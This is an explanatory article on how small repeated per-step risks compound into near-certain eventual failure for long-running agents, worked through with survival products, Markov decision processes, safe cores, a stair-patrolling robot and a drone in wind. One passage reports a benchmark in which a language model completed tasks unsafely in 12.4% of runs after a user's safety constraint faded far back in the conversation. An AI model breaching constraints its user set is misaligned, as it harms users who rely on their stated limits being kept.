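# How small repeated risks make eventual failure near-certain for long-running agents

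## How small repeated risks add up

If a machine has a small chance of making a serious mistake each time it acts, it is less likely to have avoided one the longer it runs. If that chance never drops below some fixed positive level and the machine never stops, the probability that it avoids a serious mistake forever is zero. Engineers and actuaries have long applied the mathematics behind this to machine parts and human lives. It applies equally to agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings, choose an action, observe the result and choose again. A patrol robot is an agent, and so is a large language model (a program that learns from a great deal of text how to produce more) once its operators connect it to an email account or a command line and leave it to work through a long task. Whether the conclusion holds for a particular agent depends on conditions that are often hard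 to check.

### The basic terms

A safety requirement is a rule that some bad event must never happen, such as a robot falling down a stairwell or an assistant deleting an email without approval. One violation is enough to break the requirement for good. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates safety constraints from ordinary task requirements for this reason. An agent that leaves a task unfinished can usually try again or make up for it elsewhere, but an agent that crosses a safety boundary may do damage that no later success undoes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows more precise terms from dependable computer engineering: a fault is a possible cause of a problem, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. An agent that sends a malformed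 command, notices and sends it again correctly has recovered from an error. Disclosing private data without authority is a safety failure, however good the agent's final answer is.

Time is divided into steps, such as a move, a command or an hour of driving. The hazard at step t, h(t), is the chance of a violation at that step, given that none has happened before. The survival probability S(N) is the chance of no violation through step N. The horizon is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold, and it may be infinite. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves after entering it. A violation that nobody can undo is an absorbing state, and a safe stop can be one too. "Almost surely" means with probability one. A fair coin tossed forever almost surely lands tails at some point, because an endless run of heads, though conceivable, has probability zero.

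The choice of what to count as a step matters. Shen and colleagues count only safety-critical opportunities, the moments when the agent could break the constraint. By this count, an assistant that chats for a thousand turns and handles ten deletions has had ten chances to delete wrongly.

The safety requirement also depends on the time horizon. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a finite horizon and counts a starting state as safe if the probability of reaching a failure state from it within k steps is below a chosen threshold. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) instead limits the probability of ever reaching a failure state, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the finite paths that lead from the start to a failure.

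### Multiplying the chances of survival

To be clean after two steps, an agent has to survive the first and then, having survived it, survive the second. Carrying this on for N steps gives the product formula:

S(N) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N))

The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each hazard is conditional on no earlier failure. Wang and colleagues give the same formula and point out that h(t) is an average over all the histories that reach step t without failure. Two agents with the same average can be in very different situations.

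With a constant hazard p, the probability of surviving N steps without a violation simplifies to S(N) = (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to exp(−pN), and never above it. While pN is well below one, the chance of a violation is about pN, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. The average number of steps until the first violation is the sum of the survival probabilities from step zero onwards, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p. Most agents fail sooner than that, because a few very long runs pull the average up. Survival falls to one half at about 0.69/p steps, and by 1/p steps only about 37% of agents have had no violation.

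| Hazard per step | Average steps to first violation | First step at which survival is below one half | Survival after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 99.9% |

### When survival forever is possible

The hazard at each step may fall over time if a system learns from experience or somebody keeps improving it. The system has a positive probability of surviving forever if and only if every hazard is below one and the sum of all the hazards is finite. A sequence of hazards with a finite sum is called summable.

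To prove this, first suppose the sum of the hazards is infinite. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the product formula gives S(N) ≤ exp(−(h(1) + … + h(N))), which goes to zero as N grows. A single hazard equal to one also makes the product zero. Now suppose the sum is finite and every hazard is below one. Choose a step M after which the hazards add up to at most one half. An agent that has committed no violation by step M then has probability at most one half of ever committing one, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The agent therefore survives forever with probability at least S(M)/2, which is positive because S(M) is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

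Eventual failure can be certain even when the hazards shrink towards zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving N steps is S(N) = 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero. If those hazards are squared, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, S(N) becomes (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which approaches one half. Both sequences stay positive at every step, so having some risk at every step does not by itself make eventual failure certain.

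### A floor under the risk

The sum criterion is exact, but applying it requires the averaged hazard at every step, which nobody knows for an agent whose behaviour depends on everything it has done so far. Shen and colleagues prove a result that requires only lower limits on the hazard. Suppose that after every possible safe history, the chance of a violation at opportunity k is at least ε(k). If these lower limits add up to infinity, a violation happens almost surely, because the probability of being clean after opportunity k is at most 1 − ε(k) times the probability of being clean just before it, and repeating this gives a product that goes to zero. With the same lower limit ε throughout, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Both results allow tasks to resemble one another and the agent's outputs to depend on each other in any way.

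For many agents the chance of a violation at the very next step is often zero, because trouble takes several steps to develop. The same reasoning works with blocks of steps. If, after every safe history, the chance of a violation within the next m steps is at least ε, then

S(N) ≤ (1 − ε)^⌊N/m⌋

where ⌊N/m⌋ is the whole part of N/m, the number of complete blocks. The average time to the first violation is then at most m/ε steps.

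In a small model from Wang and colleagues, an agent is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. A clean agent becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step. A contaminated agent fails with probability 0.05 per step; otherwise it recovers or stays contaminated. A clean agent cannot fail in one step, so the minimum one-step failure probability is zero and puts no limit on the average time to failure. Over two steps, a clean agent fails with probability 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, and a contaminated agent is more likely to fail than that. With a window of m = 2 steps and a minimum failure probability of ε = 0.0015, the average time to failure is at most about 1,333 steps, whatever the recovery rate. Better recovery can lengthen the average run considerably within that limit, but it cannot give the agent a positive chance of lasting forever while the other two rates stay the same.

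The argument requires the risk to stay above a fixed positive level after every safe history, not just on average. Suppose a robot's first turn takes it, with equal probability, into a closed storeroom, where it can harm nobody, or onto a loading dock, where every later step carries a 2% risk. Right after the turn, the average risk per step across many such robots is 1%. Compounding that 1% forever predicts certain failure, but half of the robots survive forever. The average among surviving robots falls as those on the dock fail, and is about 0.24% by the hundredth step after the turn. The storeroom is a simple example of a safe core, the largest set of safe states in which some choice of actions keeps the agent forever with probability one. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, for the random systems it covers,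 that a positive chance of staying safe forever goes together with a set that the system almost surely never leaves. A similar calculation applies to a machine that may or may not have a fault, since a long record without failures makes it more likely that the fault is absent.

It is hard to measure whether real agents have such a floor. Shen and colleagues tested language models on 103 scenarios in which a user states a safety constraint, the conversation moves on through harmless turns, and the user later resumes the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the constraint appeared only far back in a long conversation, and in 1.0% when the user restated it. So the hazard depends heavily on the history. But 12.4% is an average over scenarios, so the risk could still be zero after some kinds of history.

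A test with no failures also doesn't establish that the risk is zero. With a guard that restores old constraints and checks actions before they take effect, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. Even if those runs were independent (they were five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios), the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. At 0.6% per use, the chance of having no unsafe completions falls below one half after roughly 120 uses. The guard may be far safer than that, but 515 runs are too few to tell.

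### Certain in the limit, likely within a service life

No agent runs forever, so its owner can infer little about what to expect from almost-sure failure alone. Suppose each risky action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation. A machine that takes 20,000 such actions before retirement has about a 2% chance of a violation, while one that takes a risky action every second reaches a 50% chance on its ninth day. Both would almost surely commit a violation if they ran forever, but someone deciding whether to switch them on faces very different risks.

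An eventual violation can have probability 1 and still be arbitrarily unlikely within any fixed number of steps. For example, if the hazard at step t is 0.001/t, the hazards have an infinite sum, so a violation eventually occurs with probability 1, but the chance of surviving a trillion steps is still about 97%. Conversely, agents can face a high risk early on and still have a substantial chance of never failing. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a quarter of all agents fail at the first step, but half survive forever.

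When the probability of staying safe declines over an infinite horizon, *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses finite horizons and derives lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe for T steps. One of its lower bounds uses a non-negative score on the system's states. The expected score may rise by at most a fixed constant at each step. This condition is easier to satisfy than requiring that the expected score never rise, but the resulting guarantee covers only a finite horizon.

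A positive lower bound on the hazard puts an upper bound on the chance of survival, so it can be used to show that an agent will fail. An operator who wants to show that the agent is safe enough needs an upper bound on the hazard instead, and neither bound implies the other. Risk budgets rely on the upper bound: if the hazards over the required horizon add up to at most 1%, the total chance of a violation is also at most 1%.

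### What the argument assumes

The argument that small repeated risks lead to certain failure assumes that the agent runs forever, that its risk per step never falls below some positive minimum, and that nobody can reverse a violation. The popular version, (1 − p)^N with a measured p, also assumes that steps are independent and carry the same risk. The run ends if the operator retires the agent or the agent reaches a safe stop. The risk has no positive minimum if the agent can enter a safe core, or if the risks per step shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Some errors can be repaired in time, and then the error rate per step overstates the risk of a violation, perhaps by a lot. Independence is the assumption that people make most casually. The bound based on a minimum risk doesn't require it, but the popular formula does. A program that always gives the same output for the same input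 has no new chance of failing when that input is repeated, and many copies of one program may share a single flaw. Wang and colleagues treat the familiar calculation, in which 99% reliability per step leaves less than a one-half chance of 69 correct steps in a row, as only a baseline because dependence between steps can make that chance much higher or lower. They cite the coding agent SWE-agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They acknowledge that some of that drop may simply reflect harder tasks, since failed edits are not spread randomly across tasks.

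## A patrol robot: when the map of possible moves makes failure certain

In a world with finitely many states, an agent has some chance of surviving forever if it can reach a safe core, and will almost surely fail if it cannot. Which case applies depends only on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are. A robot that patrols a corridor next to a stairwell shows why.

The robot can be in the corridor, at the edge of the stairs, on its charger or at the bottom of the stairs. It chooses an action, and chance decides the outcome:

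| Place | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Patrol | Stays in the corridor (0.99) or reaches the stair edge (0.01) |
| Corridor | Dock | Reaches the charger (0.999) or the stair edge (0.001) |
| Stair edge | Back up | Returns to the corridor (0.9) or falls (0.1) |
| Charger | Stay | Remains on the charger (1) |
| Charger | Leave | Returns to the corridor (1) |

Nobody can undo a fall, so the bottom of the stairs is an absorbing state.

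A model of this form, called a Markov decision process, consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. If a worn wheel makes the stairs more dangerous, the state has to include the wheel's condition as well as the robot's position. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar robot, which moves on a grid and may end up north of its position when it tries to go east.

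A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use randomness and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once the strategy is fixed, no choices remain and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the others. If the strategy depends only on the robot's present position, the chain's states are the four places. If it uses memory, the states are whole histories, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on checking such models by computer.

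### Patrolling forever or docking at once

A robot patrols whenever it is in the corridor. Each patrol move leads to the edge with probability 0.01, and each visit to the edge ends in a fall with probability 0.1, so each patrol move carries a 0.001 chance of a fall. That risk never shrinks, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1. This takes 1,010 steps on average, 1,000 on patrol and ten at the edge, or about 17 hours at one minute per step.

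Now suppose the robot always tries to dock when it is in the corridor, and stays on the charger once it gets there. Let v be its chance of surviving forever from the corridor. It reaches the charger directly with probability 0.999. Otherwise it is at the edge, gets back to the corridor with probability 0.9 and tries again. So

v = 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.9 × v

which gives v = 0.999/0.9991, or about 0.9999. Roughly one robot in 10,000 falls on its way to the charger, and the rest are safe forever.

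Many other strategies lie between these two. A robot that makes 100 patrol moves and then docks permanently has about a 90% chance of surviving. Another might tour the building every night and recharge every morning, or plan its tours by a complex rule based on its whole history. Nobody could check all such strategies one at a time, but a theorem about end components covers them all.

### End components

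An end component is a set of states together with a set of actions, such that none of the actions can lead out of those states and the agent can get from any of the states to any other using only those actions. An agent inside an end component can therefore stay there forever and visit every state in it again and again.

The charger, with the action "stay", is an end component, and so is the bottom of the stairs. The corridor with "patrol" is not, because patrolling can lead to the edge. Adding the edge doesn't make it one, because backing up can lead to a fall. The loop between corridor and charger isn't one either, because docking sometimes ends at the edge.

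Forejt and colleagues work through an example in which repeated attempts can make success certain, just as repeated risks make the patrolling robot's fall certain. A machine can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which works with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the machine to the start, or by a risky one, which works half the time and otherwise causes a complete failure that requires a reset. The loop of safe attempts is not an end component, because each attempt has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and leaving the loop. A machine that sticks to the safe procedure therefore finishes the task almost surely, after 3.3 attempts on average.

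In 1997 the computer scientist Luca de Alfaro proved that, whatever strategy an agent follows in a finite Markov decision process, the states and actions that recur infinitely often almost surely form an end component. Chatterjee and Henzinger note in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) that this is useful because there are only finitely many end components to examine, though there are infinitely many possible histories. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) includes a converse in its statement of the theorem. Once an agent has entered an end component, some strategy keeps it there forever and almost surely uses every action of the component in every state where that action is available.

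The proof relies on how repeated chances compound. With finitely many states, an endless run must visit at least one of them infinitely often, and must use some action there infinitely often. Suppose this action leads to a particular next state with positive probability q. Each use brings a fresh chance q, whatever happened before, so the run almost surely visits the next state infinitely often too. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) gives the same intuition for a related result. So no action that the agent keeps using can lead out of the set of states it keeps visiting. The agent also keeps moving between those states, so each must be reachable from every other. This argument needs finitely many states because a drone with a continuous range of positions, for example, might never be in exactly the same state twice.

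The robot almost surely ends up either on the charger for good or at the bottom of the stairs. If it survives forever, it almost surely makes only finitely many patrol moves, so it can't keep touring every night. Some strategies with occasional tours are still possible. For example, if the robot tosses a coin each night and goes out on night k with probability 1/k², it makes fewer than two tours on average and has a positive chance of surviving forever. If it goes out with probability 1/k instead, it will almost surely fall, because the expected number of tours is infinite.

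### The best chance of surviving forever

By the theorem, the best chance of staying safe forever equals the best chance of reaching the safe core while passing only through safe states.

The chance of staying safe forever can be at least this high, because an agent that has reached the core safely can stay there. It also cannot be higher. Under any strategy, if a run never enters an unsafe state, the states it visits infinitely often are all safe, and by de Alfaro's theorem they almost surely form an end component. The agent could remain in that end component forever, so it lies inside the core, which is the largest set of safe states in which an agent can remain. Almost every run that stays safe forever therefore reaches the core, so no strategy is more likely to stay safe forever than to reach the core safely.

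In *Life Is Random, Time Is Not*, Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019) describe the same method for a wider class of long-run goals. The method identifies the best end components, then maximises the chance of reaching one of them. The second step is a standard problem, and Brázdil and colleagues note that it always has a best strategy that needs no memory or random choices. For the robot, that strategy is to dock at once, because each patrol move before docking multiplies its survival probability by 0.999, and no later move can make up for the loss.

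The core can contain states that belong to no end component. If docking never went wrong and the robot could not leave the charger, the corridor would be in the core because the robot could always dock from there, but it would belong to no end component because a docked robot could never return to the corridor.

### Finding the safe core

A short algorithm finds the core:

1. Delete every unsafe state.
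2. Delete every action that has any chance, however small, of leading to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to delete.

For the robot, step 1 removes the bottom of the stairs. Backing up might lead there, so step 2 removes that action. The edge now has no actions left, so step 3 removes it. On the next pass, the algorithm removes both patrolling and docking because they might lead to the edge, and then removes the corridor because it has no actions left. On the pass after that, it removes "leave", which leads to the corridor. The charger still has "stay", and nothing else needs deleting, so the core is the charger alone.

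The agent can stay forever in the states that remain, because each of them has an action that cannot lead out. The algorithm deletes a state only if every action there has some chance of leading to a state it deleted earlier, so an agent in a deleted state cannot be certain of staying safe. Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always stops.

The algorithm treats a one-in-a-billion outcome the same as a likely one. This is correct for a rule such as "never fall", because a fall happens after finitely many steps and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability. If a fall is possible, the probability of staying safe is therefore below one. The same treatment would be wrong for a goal that the agent must eventually reach. A patrolling robot could go on forever without reaching the edge, yet it almost surely gets there, meaning with probability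 one. Brihaye and colleagues use the word "sure" for what happens in every possible run. They explain the difference by imagining an opponent who picks the outcomes and could forever prevent something that almost surely happens when the outcomes are random.

One can also work backwards from the unsafe states, marking a state once each of its actions might lead to a marked one. Chatterjee and Henzinger call the resulting set an attractor. Either method takes a minute by hand for four states, but realistic models are much bigger. If a robot has to track thirty doors, each open or shut, the model has over a billion states for every position the robot can be in. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) tests the backward method on planning problems in which actions have several possible outcomes and no probabilities. The method failed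 even with binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets of states, because the diagrams exploded in size after a few steps.

### What the graph decides and what needs numbers

Drawn as a graph, the model has an arrow for every possible move. The algorithm uses only this graph. If the agent starts in the core, its best strategy survives forever with certainty. If it starts outside but has a safe path to the core, survival is possible but not certain. Without such a path, survival has probability zero whatever the agent does. The graph also determines which of these answers holds for any fixed strategy that looks only at the present state. (It doesn't for strategies that change with time, as the tours with probabilities 1/k and 1/k² show.)

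The probabilities determine how likely survival is and how long it takes to fail:

| Robot | Survival forever | Chance of surviving forever | Average steps to a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols forever | Impossible | 0 | 1,010 |
| Patrols forever, reaching the edge 100 times less often | Impossible | 0 | 100,010 |
| Docks at once | Possible | 99.99% | Infinite |
| Docks at once, missing the charger 10 times as often | Possible | 99.9% | Infinite |
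| Docks at once and never misses the charger | Certain | 100% | Never falls |

Making the patrol a hundred times safer lets the robot last about a hundred times as long, but it is still certain to fail eventually. Perfect docking makes survival certain because it removes an arrow from the graph.

People choosing between strategies usually want to know how likely each one is to fail. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines its safe set as the states from which the agent can keep its chance of visiting an unsafe state within a given tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the set includes the corridor, where the robot can keep its risk to about 0.01%, but not the edge, where the risk is about 10%. The safe core would exclude both.

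A program that ignores the graph can get these numbers badly wrong. A common method, value iteration, calculates the chance of a fall within one step, then within two steps and so on, until the figures stop changing much. If a program applies this to the endless patrol and stops when no figure changes by more than 0.01, it stops after two rounds and reports a 0.1% chance of ever falling from the corridor, when the true chance is 100%. Brázdil and colleagues say that standard tools had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade before their paper. The solution was to compute an upper limit as well as the lower one that value iteration gives, and to stop when the two were close together. But end components can keep the upper limit from coming down. At the charger, the equation requires only that the risk of a fall now equals the risk one step later, so any number satisfies it. An upper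 limit that starts at 100% stays there until the program identifies the charger as an end component without a fall in it and sets the risk to zero.

All this assumes that the robot knows where it is. If it doesn't, it could keep a list of the places where it might be and apply the graph reasoning to these lists. That works for checking whether the robot can be certain never to fall, since every place on the list must then be safe. But for more complicated requirements, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) show in *Revelations* that this method can give both false positives and false negatives. In their example, the agent may visit a bad state only finitely many times. It almost surely ends up in that state, but its list never gets more specific than "good or bad" and doesn't show how much more likely "bad" has become. For requirements of this type, no algorithm can decide in every case whether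 an agent has a strategy that almost surely succeeds.

### A fire on the charger

Now suppose that the charger has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of catching fire while the robot stays on it, and that a fire counts as a safety violation. The algorithm first deletes the fire and the bottom of the stairs. "Stay" might now lead to a deleted state, so the algorithm removes it in the same pass as "back up". It then deletes the edge and then the corridor, as before. "Leave" now leads to a deleted state, so the charger has no safe moves left and the algorithm deletes it too. The core is empty, and the robot's best chance of surviving forever drops from 99.99% to zero.

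In practice almost nothing has changed. At one step per minute, a robot that docks at once and stays on the charger lasts about 1,900 years on average, compared with 17 hours for one that keeps patrolling. A program that stops value iteration when its figures change by less than one in a million would miss the risk of fire and still report a 99.99% chance of surviving forever.

For any fixed number of steps, the chance of survival changes smoothly as the hazard of a fire goes to zero. But the chance of surviving forever is zero for every positive hazard and jumps to 99.99% when the hazard is exactly zero. Brihaye and colleagues give a similar example, a small Markov chain in which each round takes a random number of steps, and relate it to a server that must answer requests within a time limit. The chance that a round exceeds 31 steps is slightly less than one in a billion, yet the chain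 almost surely exceeds that limit, and any longer one, infinitely often.

No realistic test can distinguish a hazard of one in a billion from a hazard of zero. A fleet of 1,000 docked robots would have to run for nearly six years to have a 95% chance of even one fire. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) face the same difficulty in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, where a program learns about a system by sampling its behaviour. They have to give the program, in advance, a positive lower limit on every nonzero probability. If that limit is one in a million, several million steps on the charger without a fire are good evidence that it cannot catch fire. If the true hazard is one in a billion, that conclusion is wrong, and nothing in the data reveals the error. Anyone who sets a probability to zero in the model is claiming that the event cannot happen,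 and that claim needs support from the charger's physics or construction.

Leaving out a possible outcome of an action can make the computed core too large but never too small, so the finding that a robot could survive forever is only as reliable as the model's list of things that can go wrong. Leaving out an action has the opposite effect, so the finding that a patrolling robot must eventually fall could change if the model included another action, such as fitting a gate at the top of the stairs.

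Because the chance of surviving forever is so sensitive to tiny hazards, it also may not be the right thing to measure. The risk over a fixed period is still useful. Over ten years on the charger, at one step per minute, the chance of a fire is about 0.5%. The fire matters even sooner, since after about 70 days it has added as much risk as the original trip to the charger. An operator could instead include the end of the robot's service in the model. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* allows this, because it counts only the unsafe states that the agent visits before the run reaches a terminal state. Suppose a docked robot has a one-in-a-million chance per step of going into permanent, safe retirement, which would take about two years on average. Retirement is then a new safe core, and the best chance of avoiding both a fall and a fire forever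 rises from zero to about 99.9%, close to the 99.99% before the fire was added. The chance of getting through the first two years is above 99.8% in all three versions of the model.

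## A drone in gusty wind: when no region is safe forever

The theorem about end components does not cover a drone, because a drone's position varies continuously, while the patrol robot has only four possible positions. Suppose a drone must stay within a fixed sideways distance of its planned path, and its controller corrects its position ten times a second. Gust sizes follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so large gusts are rare but no size is impossible.

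In the simplest version, the drone's position error at each step is an independent draw from a bell curve. The chance that an error exceeds five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is about 5.7 in ten million, so the first such error takes about 1.7 million steps on average, or 48 hours.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Chance of crossing per step | Average time to first crossing | Same, if extreme errors are more common |
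|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 in 10 million | 48 hours | 75 seconds |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 1.6 years | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 2.6 in a trillion | 1,240 years | 6 minutes |

The last column replaces the bell curve with a similar curve with heavier tails (Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), scaled to the same standard deviation. An hour of flight provides only 36,000 errors, far too few to measure the chance of a six-standard-deviation error directly. The long times in the third column therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

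### Why the drone eventually leaves any bounded region

Real errors are not fresh at each step, because a drone that is off to the left now will probably still be off to the left a tenth of a second later. In a more realistic model, the controller removes a tenth of the error at each step and a new gust adds a random amount:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k)

Here x(k) is the error at step k, measured in units of its long-run standard deviation, and w(k) is the effect of the gust, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The limit is again five.

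A large enough gust can push the drone outside its limits in one step from any position within them. The chance of this is smallest at the centre, where it is about 2 in 10^30. Because the chance is at least this large after any safe history, the drone will almost surely leave its limits eventually. We get a more useful bound by looking 20 steps ahead, when the drone has at least a 4.7 in ten million chance of being outside its limits, wherever it started within them. By the block argument, the average time to the first crossing is then at most 49 days.

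Even the best controller leaves some minimum risk from each gust, because it has to act before the gust arrives. It can aim for the centre of the safe region, but a large enough gust can still push the drone out from there. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake give the example of a small camera-guided aircraft flying among obstacles in a strong wind. They point out that a manoeuvre that is stable only near its intended course will eventually fail with probability one under Gaussian uncertainty, so they calculate the risk over a limited time instead.

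A controller that reacts continuously could in principle do better. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, study systems under Brownian noise, the continuous-time counterpart of tiny Gaussian pushes. One type of control rule keeps such a system inside its safe region with probability one. But in their example, the force this rule requires grows without limit as the system approaches the edge, roughly in inverse proportion to the remaining distance. Without the noise, a bounded force is enough. Real motors can't supply unlimited force, so this rule doesn't help an actual drone.

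### Gusts with a maximum size

Now suppose that the controller halves the error at each step and that no gust can move the drone more than 50 cm. A drone within 1 m of its path has at most 50 cm of error left after the correction, and the gust adds at most another 50 cm, so the drone stays within 1 m forever. The band within 1 m of the path is an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside.

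If gusts can instead move the drone by any amount up to 51 cm, the drone will almost surely leave the band eventually, though it may take a very long time. Seven gusts in a row to the same side, all close enough to the maximum, push it out from any starting point in the band, and every block of seven steps has a positive chance of producing such a run. The extra centimetre reduces the probability of surviving forever from one to zero, much as the risk of fire did for the robot on its charger.

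Real wind presumably has some maximum strength. But an engineer who relies on that maximum has to know what it is, and records of ordinary gusts are weak evidence about the strongest possible gust.

### A chance of lasting forever requires an invariant set

The same either-or holds for many systems besides this drone. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* proves that, under certain conditions, a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if its safe region contains an invariant set. The conditions are these:

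- Time moves in steps, and the next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance.
- The safe region is compact, which for ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its own edge.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The possible disturbances also form a compact set, and every neighbourhood of every disturbance in that set has a positive probability.

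The last condition excludes Gaussian gusts, for which the floor under the hazard already settles the matter.

One direction is easy, since a system that starts in an invariant set stays there. For the other, let V(x) be the chance of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Continuity and compactness guarantee that V reaches a maximum, m, at some safe state. At that state, m is the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero. Since V never exceeds m, the average can equal m only if V almost surely equals m at the next state. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system almost surely stays forever among safe states where V equals m. Therefore m is one.

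So far, the proof shows only that a system starting in the set stays there with probability one. Suppose some possible disturbance could still push the system out. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out too, and together they have a positive probability. This contradicts the first part of the proof, so no possible disturbance can push the system out. Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate had already published the probability-one version of the result in 2014, for a broad class of random processes on compact sets.

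The requirement still applies when a controller can choose its actions. In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) study sets in which a controller can keep a system forever with at least a given probability. They report that any such set contains a smaller one in which a controller can keep the system regardless of disturbances.

An invariant set can be useful even if it is small. In one example from *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees*, the safe region is a disc of radius 1 and the largest invariant set covers only 10% of it. From a point 0.45 from the centre, outside the invariant set, the method certifies at least a 94% chance of staying safe forever. It only has to account for the risk in the few steps before the system enters the invariant set. An older method, which multiplies its guarantee by 97% for every step of the run, certifies almost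 nothing beyond 100 steps. Both guarantees come from sampled disturbances and hold with 99.9% confidence.

### Bounds that grow with time

When no invariant set exists, one can still ask how likely the drone is to leave during a flight of a given length. A common method assigns each position x a score B(x), which is never negative and is at least 1 outside the limits. If the expected score rises by at most c per step while the drone is inside, then

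chance of leaving within N steps ≤ B(start) + cN

To prove this, Steinhardt and Tedrake imagine freezing the drone at the moment it leaves the region. Its expected score after N steps is then at most B(start) + cN. The score is never negative and is at least 1 if the drone has left, so the expected score is at least the probability that it has left. The mathematician Harold Kushner derived similar bounds in the 1960s, and Steinhardt and Tedrake added a general algorithm for finding good scores.

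The quality of the bound depends heavily on the score. For the drone that corrects a tenth of its error per step and starts at the centre with a limit of five, three possible scores compare as follows:

| Score inside the limits | Allowed growth c per step | Guarantees a risk below 1% for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.13 | Less than one step |
| (x/5)² | 0.0076 | One step |
| Proportional to exp(0.425x²) − 1, reaching 1 at the limit | 0.0000041 | 4 minutes |

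With the first score, c is the highest one-step hazard, about 13% for a drone at the edge. This far overstates the average hazard over the flight because the drone is hardly ever there. The exponential score does better because it is tiny near the centre, where the drone spends most of its time, and rises steeply towards the limit. Steinhardt and Tedrake use exponential scores for this reason. Even so, the guarantee is conservative, since the true risk stays below 1% for at least 29 minutes.

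After about 6.7 hours, the best bound in the table passes 100% and becomes useless. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) uses a refinement by Kushner that accounts for the controller's tendency to pull high scores down. In the most favourable case, the bound on the chance of leaving is 1 − (1 − B(start))(1 − β)^N, where β is a fixed allowance for growth. This never passes 100%, but it approaches 100% as N grows, as any correct bound must here, because the drone does eventually leave.

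The bound does not depend on N only when c = 0, and the chance of ever leaving is then at most B(start). In that case B is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value never rises. Steinhardt and Tedrake observe that for smooth systems no supermartingale of the required kind exists unless the noise fades to zero near the point where the controller tries to hold the system.

The reason is similar to the proof about invariant sets. At the lowest-scoring position in a bounded safe region, a gust can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The expected score rises unless the drone almost surely moves to a position with the same lowest score. In that case the lowest-scoring positions form an invariant set, which Gaussian gusts rule out.

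When a supermartingale exists, *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses it to find a time after which the remaining chance of a violation is negligible, then applies a separate finite-time bound to the risk before that time. This can work only if the risk falls toward zero over time, as it might for a vehicle whose disturbances shrink as it comes to rest.

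### Constraining the next step or the whole window

A controller can also limit risk in flight by ruling out dangerous actions. Many controllers check only the next step, for example by requiring that the average motion satisfy a safety condition, or that the next movement satisfy it with 90% probability. The small remaining risk at each step still adds up over a long flight.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, constrain a longer-term probability instead. Let F be the chance that the system stays safe throughout the next ten units of time under its ordinary controller, with a target of 90%. While F is above the target, an action may lower F's expected value, but only at a rate that shrinks as F approaches 90%. If F is below the target, the action has to raise F's expected value. F is slow to compute, but this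 can be done before the flight, so during the flight the controller only has to check how each action would change F at that moment. If F starts above 90% and every action obeys the rule, the expected value of F stays at or above 90%.

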